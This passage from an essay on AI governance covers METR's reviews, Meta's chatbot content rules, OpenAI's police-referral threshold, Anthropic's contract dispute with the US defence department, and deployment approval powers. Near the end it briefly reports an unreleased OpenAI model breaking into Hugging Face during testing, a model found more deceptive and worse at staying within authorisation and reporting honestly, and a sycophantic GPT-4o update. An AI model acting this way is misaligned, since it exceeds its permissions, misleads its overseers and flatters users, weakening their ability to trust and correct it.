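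Reviewers who do run tests also face limits. In June, METR (2026) tested the model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. It concluded that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR disclosed all of this, so readers can see how much of the evidence came from Anthropic.

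In October, Anthropic gave outside reviewers more access. Six METR staff received company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, according to Kanehiro Akinai's 2026 report for the Japanese news site *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*. Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, although it could still remove confidential information.

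The first results appeared in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI could add to the danger. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds are missing.

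A careful summary can leave out useful information, as one of the figures shows. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

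## Three cases of written rules and what their wording decided

After an AI system launches, nobody can run new tests for every conversation, so people settle most questions about what it may do by consulting a written rule. Three disputes in 2025 and 2026 each depended on one word in such a rule: "acceptable" at Meta, "imminent" at OpenAI, and "lawful" between Anthropic and the US defence department.

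### What Meta marked as acceptable

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to the story, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document ran to more than 200 pages. It defined the chatbot behaviour that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products, including the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

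Under these standards a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could also compliment a child's looks, but not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Despite a general ban on hate speech, it could write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could make up a story about the health of a living member of the British royal family if it added that the story was untrue. But it could not give definitive medical, legal or financial advice in words such as "I recommend".

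The document often set limits by giving examples on either side of a line. For the request "kids fighting", a picture of a boy punching a girl was acceptable, and a realistic picture of one girl impaling another was not. This method is practical for contractors, who need to reach the same answer quickly. The document cautioned that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". But with only two labels, contractors have no separate label for an answer that is plainly wrong but less extreme than the forbidden example, so it ends up as permitted.

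This approach may have come from moderating users' posts. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor interviewed by Reuters, distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces the material itself. Social media companies have years of practice in deciding how bad a user's post must be before they delete it, and leaving a distasteful post up doesn't make it the company's own statement. If Meta carried that habit over to chatbots, it would have asked how bad its own words to a child had to be before it forbade them. This is a guess about the drafting, but it fits the text.

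It is hard to imagine the lawyers, the engineers or the ethicist publicly defending the passages on children, and Meta didn't try. They may all have approved the document because sharing the approval made each of them read less closely. Suppose that a single reviewer who knows that nobody else will check the text has a 70 per cent chance of spotting a bad passage. If three departments review it instead, each assuming that the others are reading closely, each might have only a 20 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of them spots the passage is then about 49 per cent, assuming they review it independently.

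Chance that one careful reviewer misses it = 30%

Chance that all three departments miss it = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

The figures are invented, but they show how three signatures can be worth less than one.

The departments may also have looked for different things. A lawyer looks for sentences that could create liability, and would have welcomed the disclaimers and the ban on "I recommend". An engineer wants to know whether two contractors would label the same answer the same way. Policy staff compare the text with the company's public promises. The sentence about romantic conversations is clear and easy to apply, so it might satisfy the engineer, but it should have alarmed the lawyer and the policy staff. So these different concerns can't be the whole explanation, unless some of the readers never saw the sentence.

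That could have happened if people added examples after the departments had approved the main text. Markey (2025), a Democratic senator, asked Meta how it added examples to the document, who approved each one, and whether the people who red-team the chatbots used the document. If they did, a tester who got a chatbot to have a romantic conversation with a child could have recorded the result as a pass.

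Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which already prohibited content that sexualises children. If so, Meta had a sound general policy but gave its trainers examples that contradicted it. Stone also conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent.

Meta removed the passages on romance and flirting with children after Reuters asked about them. It had not revised other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to share the updated document, so outsiders couldn't check the correction.

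Hawley (2025), the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee, announced an investigation the day after the report appeared. He demanded every draft and marked-up version of the standards, the related safety reviews, and documents showing who had decided to remove the passages and when. His letter and Markey's opened inquiries and contain no findings. Markey took the episode as evidence that Meta has no regard for child safety, while Meta maintains that it was a mistake. The drafts both letters requested could help resolve this dispute, because a draft in which somebody objected and was overruled would point to a deliberate choice, while an example added after the last review would support Meta's explanation.

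### When OpenAI would call the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and a staff member at a school, and finally herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI shut down the account for breaking its rules, but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that would justify a referral. The user later opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name.

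About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed ChatGPT conversations in which a user had described gun violence over several days, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Some urged senior managers to contact the police, but management decided against it.

Lawsuits make more specific claims. Bond (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR, in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, that people who were at the school filed thirty complaints in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended a referral and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that the chief executive, Sam Altman,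 ratified it. The phrase means that the plaintiff believes the claim but doesn't assert it from direct knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved and denied that public relations played any part.

| | OpenAI's statements | Press reports | Allegations in lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff concluded | The account broke the rules but fell short of the threshold for a referral | Some staff saw warning signs and wanted to call the police | Investigators found a credible threat to real people |
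| Who decided | Not Lehane | Management | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
| Why | No credible and imminent planning | The activity didn't meet the threshold | The company put its image ahead of safety |

The lawyers' part in the decision is less clear. Kwon told NPR that the legal department and the investigators both report to him and work on the standards for referrals. So the lawyers help write the rule, but this doesn't show what they advised in June 2025. The Decoder attributes the decision only to management, and The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) to the company's leadership.

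These accounts also differ on what the staff were arguing about. In The Decoder's version, some employees saw signs of possible violence, while in The Next Web's they saw an imminent risk of serious harm. If they thought violence was only possible, they were asking managers to report someone who fell below the threshold, and a better-worded rule might have helped. If they thought it was imminent, they believed she had already met the threshold, but managers read the same conversations differently. In that case, who had the final say would have mattered more than the wording.

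Both versions of the wording were strict. An OpenAI spokeswoman described the test as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote of "planning", which is narrow because a person can be dangerous without making a plan, or without telling a chatbot about it. "Imminent" is narrower still. The attack came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who took the word literally could say the decision followed the rule, even though it failed the people the rule was supposed to protect.

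#### The case for a high threshold

O'Leary's letter stresses the privacy of the vast majority of users who do nothing wrong. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and many of those who write about violence are novelists, angry people who will never act, or people frightened by their own thoughts. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers look at 50,000 such accounts a year and ten of these users will later attack someone. The difficulty is the same as with the hospital's infection alert.

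| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers referred to the police | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Other users referred | 50 | 2,500 |
| Referrals that concern a future attacker | About 1 in 14 | About 1 in 279 |

With the lower threshold, the company identifies five more attackers and sends the police another 2,450 reports about people who would have hurt nobody. Some would find armed officers at their door because of a short story. Others might stop telling anyone about their thoughts once they learned that the company passes conversations to the police, and that includes telling a chatbot that could have directed them to help. The police would also have to sort through the reports, and might start to ignore them, as nurses ignore an alert that is usually wrong.

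The opposing argument is that each company sees only part of the evidence. According to The Decoder, the same user had allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. Each company might reasonably find its own evidence too weak to report, but a police officer with evidence from both, and perhaps earlier records, could disagree. Requiring a company to find a threat credible before reporting it leaves the judgement to the party with the least information.

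Reviewers also had no step between a ban and a call to the police, at least in the public accounts. The ban protected OpenAI's product from a user the company considered dangerous, but it also ended conversations that might have made her intentions clearer to staff. She kept using ChatGPT through the second account. Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack, because that would have depended on what the police did with it.

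#### The revised threshold

O'Leary told the Canadian ministers that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible". Reviewers can now identify a potential risk even if a user hasn't discussed "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

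In April, after the revision, OpenAI's central wording was the same. It still stated publicly that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, as Bond reported. But reviewers now accept different evidence of such a risk. The two published tests look almost the same, although by OpenAI's account the old and new interpretations lead to opposite decisions in the Tumbler Ridge case.

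O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with the experts "several months ago", but gave no date for the new criteria. If the criteria were in force before 10 February, staff could have applied them to accounts they had already banned, and might have made the referral in time. When an organisation changes a threshold, it has to decide whether to reopen old cases, and it may not have assigned anyone to do that work.

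Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. The premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, thought OpenAI's commitments didn't go far enough. The Next Web pointed out that the commitments were all voluntary and that no Canadian law at the time required an AI company to report a threat. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them. The courts have not yet settled who made the decision in June 2025.

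### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Meta and OpenAI wrote their rules for their own staff, while Anthropic and the US defence department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had to agree on theirs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiation in detail.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the defence department allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026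 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every department contract for AI services.

Some possible uses show how far the two texts differ.

| Use | Anthropic's terms | "Any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising foreign intelligence | Allowed | Allowed |
| Letting a weapon choose and attack people with no human decision | Forbidden | Allowed if lawful |
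| Searching bought data on millions of Americans for suspicious behaviour | Forbidden if it counts as mass surveillance | Allowed unless a law forbids it |

Someone still has to interpret either text. If a soldier approves ten of a machine's targets a minute, one reader might call that autonomous warfare and another might not. Whether a use is "lawful" depends on legal advice, which in practice comes first from the department's own lawyers. A court may never hear about the use, especially if it is secret.

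#### Each side's reasons

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different kind of reason for each restriction. On weapons, he argued from training and testing that Claude wasn't reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He told the department that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models fail, and that it was not second-guessing military expertise. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Engineers are well placed to make the first argument. The second is a political judgement about gaps in the law, on which an AI company has no special authority, although it may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it objects to. Anthropic also said that giving up the restrictions would contradict its founding values.

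The department objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued similarly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier's board. Operators have an interest too, because soldiers already train in the law of war and would have more to remember under pressure if each software company set its own limits.

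Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, and it had very little practical control over them. Its restrictions existed only in writing. The company could not see what the department typed into Claude, or alter or switch off a model the department had installed.

Part of the dispute came from different readings of one offer. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. They may have meant this as flexibility. In a memo three months later, Michael described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". An officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably agree with him, because an exception that depends on a supplier answering the phone works much like a veto. The court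 found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

Michael also cited a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. He took the question as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. The record before the California court didn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or something else. Before the department acted, Amodei had told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

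#### From a contract dispute to a security risk

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

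The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The department's formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported Hegseth's wider ban, but by then customers had already had to work out which version to obey, and more than a hundred had contacted Anthropic with questions and fears.

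Anthropic went to court in California and Washington because the department had relied on two statutes with different definitions.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Words at issue | "Sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function", "otherwise subvert" | Similar words, and also "manipulate" |
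| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld by two judges to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that section 3252 concerns hidden acts such as sabotage, and that Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. Her ruling rested partly on how the department had made its decision. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary responsible for intelligence, but Michael wrote the four-page assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, saying "we are very close here".

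The statute also requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth's papers contained a sentence to that effect, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered such measures. She noted that the department could simply have stopped buying Claude. This is a clear case of decoupling, since Hegseth made the required statement apparently without anyone doing the work it described.

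The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the opinion, the majority held that "manipulate" requires no bad motive because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using an old version for ever. The majority therefore saw a covered risk even though Anthropic can't switch Claude off remotely. It also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break without examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude.

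Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", show that "manipulate" means deliberate subversion and deception. She warned that the majority's reading would force the next supplier to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. An explainer on Lawfare, a legal website, had found no earlier rulings on either statute and no American company known to have received the label.

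The rulings differed mostly because the courts applied different statutes, and the Washington appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, violating the First Amendment. The appeals court held that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term.

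For now, the California ruling has removed one designation and the other remains in force. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The litigation concerns the penalties for refusing the clause, so even a final ruling may not settle whether a supplier should be able to forbid a lawful use.

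### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its defence department's rules require legal reviews of new weapons. The reviewing lawyers depend on engineers to explain what the weapon does and on military operators to explain how they will use it.

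An invented example shows why they need both. Suppose an army wants a drone that recognises military vehicles, and its engineers find that the software correctly classifies 98 per cent of military vehicles and 98 per cent of civilian ones.

| Place | Vehicles | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road near a front line | 900 military, 100 civilian | 882 | 2 |
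| City street | 50 military, 950 civilian | 49 | 19 |

In the desert nearly every target is military, but in the city more than a quarter are civilian. The law of war forbids attacks that don't distinguish between civilians and military targets, and a lawyer can't apply that rule using the 98 per cent figure alone. Someone who knows the operations has to tell the lawyer where the drone will fly. The lawyer might then approve it only for areas without civilian traffic, but the soldiers who launch the drones have to know about that condition for it to protect anyone.

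The 2023 version of the defence department's directive on autonomous weapons requires an additional review for some of them. Senior officials responsible for policy and for research and engineering, together with the second-highest military officer, must approve such a weapon before formal development begins. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The reviewers therefore have to interpret "appropriate", much as a company complying with the EU's AI Act has to interpret a similar word.

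Anthropic's claim that Claude isn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare is the kind of evidence a weapons review needs. If Claude can't tell soldiers from civilians well enough, using it to select targets without human control would probably be unlawful, so "any lawful use" and Anthropic's terms would both forbid it, at least until Claude improved. In a weapons review, the company's engineers could present their evidence and the state would decide what followed from it. During the contract negotiation, the company drew its own conclusion and made it a condition of sale, which the department treated as an attempt to control operations.

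The weaknesses of a review help explain why a supplier might also want terms in the contract. The state reviews its own weapons and usually keeps the results secret. It may decide that a general-purpose language model is not a weapon if the model only summarises reports, even when officers choose targets from those summaries. The review also does not cover the surveillance of Americans, which was half of the dispute.

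Anthropic often releases new versions of Claude, and each one replaces the whole model, so the department and outside cloud companies test each version before anyone uses it in operations. If lawyers had approved a targeting system because an earlier version made few mistakes, they would need to look at the new test results before relying on that approval again.

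## Who may approve, delay or stop a deployment

Before anyone reviews a new version of a system, someone has to decide whether it needs a review and who should do it. People often settle this by classing the question as legal, technical or commercial. If extending the electricity supplier's chatbot is classed as a legal question, the lawyer decides. If it is classed as technical, the engineers decide, and if it is classed as commercial, the head of customer service can go ahead without the lawyer or the engineers.

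### Professional jurisdiction

The sociologist Andrew Abbott explained why such labels matter in *The System of Professions* (1988). His central idea is jurisdiction, a profession's recognised claim to decide a certain kind of problem. Professions compete for jurisdiction, and one usually gains it where another has lost or neglected it. Heavy drinking, for example, has been a sin for the clergy, a crime for the courts and a disease for doctors.

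Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Diagnosis classifies a problem in the profession's own terms, treatment is what the profession does about it, and inference is the reasoning needed when the diagnosis doesn't make the treatment obvious. Whoever makes the diagnosis has a good chance of keeping control of the inference and treatment too. If the supplier's lawyer diagnoses the oxygen customer's question as a matter of licence conditions, the treatment will be a notice, whereas an engineer who diagnoses it as a matter of recall will run more tests.

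A profession's jurisdiction can also be partial. It may work under another profession's orders, or only advise while the other decides. Abbott found that the boundaries are clearest in statutes and public statements and much vaguer in the workplace, where people pick up each other's tasks. A product manager who has sat through thirty legal reviews will start to answer legal questions, often correctly.

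Companies draw these boundaries when they write their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers only capabilities that could cause "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This version dropped persuasion because it didn't fit that definition. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them, which puts the same risk in the hands of different people, with different powers over a launch. Ten days after the framework's date, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, a kind of harm the framework wasn't designed to catch.

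### From advice to a power to halt

People who "review" a launch may have very different powers.

| Authority | What its holder can do | How the launch can go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Give an opinion | Nobody asks, or the manager disagrees |
| Required review | See the evidence before the decision | The manager overrules the reviewer, or somebody decides that no review is needed |
| Sign-off | Withhold a signature | Someone more senior signs |
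| Veto | Refuse, with no appeal to management | The company changes the rule that grants the veto |
| Power to halt | Stop a system already in training or use | Whoever controls the restart allows it |

Under OpenAI's framework, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards and the remaining risk. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of leaders from several parts of the company, which recommends whether to deploy. Management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. So the group with the most detailed evidence must review a deployment but cannot veto it. The group is also expected to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

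OpenAI announced in December 2023 that its board could hold back a model even if management had judged it safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval OpenAI needed for its new corporate structure, obtained a commitment that the board's safety committee could order safeguards, including halting a release. OpenAI therefore cannot quietly change that part of the arrangement.

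Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that applied for most of 2025, gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead, they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of the directors. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) allows the general release of a model that has reached one of its danger levels only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" has found the safety case adequate.

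| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Management, on the advisory group's recommendation | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Who could overrule them | The board | The board | Not specified |
| What the company publishes | Scope of testing, results and reasons for deploying, with deletions | Summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on its most advanced models |

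At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer both sign off on a deployment. Because the officer is an employee of the company the CEO runs, the second signature helps only if the officer can refuse without risking their job.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what the framework requires from what it only encourages or allows. The paper concludes that the framework guarantees no mitigation and leaves the chief executive free to deploy dangerous capabilities. This is a fair reading of the text, and events in 2026 gave some idea of how OpenAI's management would use that freedom.

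Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with "critical" cyberattack abilities until it has specified safeguards that meet a critical standard. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" such abilities in its forthcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the critical threshold. Two days later the company released Astra with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

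The label slowed a valuable product and made the company spend money on safeguards. But OpenAI also decided which safeguards were sufficient, and it was rewriting the framework during the same weeks. An outsider can't easily tell whether the safeguards met the standard or OpenAI based the standard on them.

OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra 6.1 after internal tests showed that the model did not meet safety standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The news came out a day before the company's annual developer conference. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports the explanation given by Saachi Jain, the head of safety, that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised,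 and the other whether it honestly reported what it had done. Jain's explanation doesn't show whether she could have stopped the release if management had wanted it.

### "Legal says it is fine"

A reviewer has little power if someone else can decide that a launch doesn't need a review. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, shared a Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve new models before either company released them. In late 2022 Microsoft tried an early version of GPT-4 on some users in India without the board's review. When the *New York Times* reported this in 2024, Microsoft first denied it and later confirmed it.

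One dispute inside OpenAI was over GPT-4 Turbo, an update the company announced in November 2023. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reported that chief executive Sam Altman told chief technology officer Mira Murati that the legal department had said the model didn't need to go through the joint board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who told her he had not said that.

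Murati later gave a similar account under oath. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that, in a video deposition played in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she said Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the board. She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). She answered no when asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth.

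Her testimony is strong evidence that the two men's accounts differed, but weaker evidence of why. Altman may have misheard or simplified something Kwon told him, or he may have invented it. Murati described her criticism of him as "completely management related", in the transcript quoted by techyes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) noted that Musk's lawyers cited the testimony in cross-examination to attack Altman's credibility. Two directors who joined OpenAI's board later, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, have pointed to a law firm's review that found no safety concern that required replacing Altman, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. That review considered why the board briefly dismissed him in 2023, which is a separate matter from who said what about GPT-4 Turbo.

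Even if Kwon had said exactly what Altman reported, he would have answered only part of the question. A lawyer can say whether the agreement with Microsoft requires a review of an updated model, but the review is meant to settle the technical question of whether the update has made the model more dangerous.

The supplier could make this mistake without anyone saying anything false. The head of customer service asks the lawyer whether the licence forbids the chatbot to answer power-cut questions from people with medical equipment. The lawyer replies that no condition forbids it. At the Thursday meeting, someone summarises this as "legal has cleared it". An engineer who was about to ask for another month of testing decides not to, because she assumes somebody has weighed the danger. The minutes record that neither legal nor engineering objected.

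Legal approval is especially likely to end a discussion, because other staff don't feel qualified to question it and often can't read it. Companies restrict the circulation of legal advice to keep it confidential in court, so staff hear about it from whoever asked for it. Murati could check because she was senior enough to ask the general counsel herself. A junior tester at the supplier would probably have to accept the head of customer service's version.

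OpenAI's 2025 framework closes one form of this gap. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. In Abbott's terms, the group has jurisdiction over the limits of its own authority. But it can't decide a doubtful case if nobody tells it that the case exists.

### Responsible, but unable to decide

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) drew on interviews with the people in charge of ethics at technology companies, whom it called "ethics owners", and found a similar weakness in many of their jobs. They were supposed to handle ethical problems across a whole company while working within three of its assumptions: that the best technical people should be trusted to judge for themselves, that problems have technical solutions, and that whatever the company does must make sense in the market. An ethics owner could get a checklist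 adopted fairly easily, since it fitted all three, but found it much harder to argue that the company should not build a profitable product.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) described three obstacles facing ethics staff in companies. Product launches set the pace of work, so a concern that would delay one was unwelcome. Companies rewarded what they could measure, which put ethics at a disadvantage. Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on to get things done. Without authority, these workers had to persuade product teams one at a time, and they took a personal risk whenever they raised a problem.

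Engineers who build the systems can be in much the same position. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21. They found that people who could identify an ethical problem often lacked the power to resolve it, partly because they couldn't risk their jobs or, in some cases, their visas. More training in spotting problems would do little to help them. The Chinese red-teamers whom Ren and colleagues studied had even less standing.

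These studies rely on interviews with people who chose to take part, and frustrated staff may be more willing to talk. They also record only one side of each argument. A manager who rejected a worker's objection might have had a good reason that the worker never heard.

The third obstacle is reorganisation. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides described the same arrangement, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself. OpenAI added that all of them report to Jain. Specialists who work alongside the engineers may hear of problems sooner. But when a danger combines two subjects,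 such as a model that uses hacking skills to get around its own safeguards, Jain or someone near her has to notice the connection.

By November, doubts had spread well beyond ethics teams. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told the news site Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some thought researchers could solve the problem. Others wanted the companies to keep such models for internal use, or to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

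Mills's sources are anonymous and "many" is not a proportion, so we can't tell from the report what share of staff agree, but it does show a disagreement about which decision needs approval. Most approval procedures cover the decision to release a model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, and even a perfect veto over releases would not have prevented that. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

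OpenAI has begun to move the decision earlier, into training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has also made continuous monitoring compulsory for such training on its most capable models, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing required. People who can impose such a requirement on a research team have real authority, even if their job titles don't reflect it.

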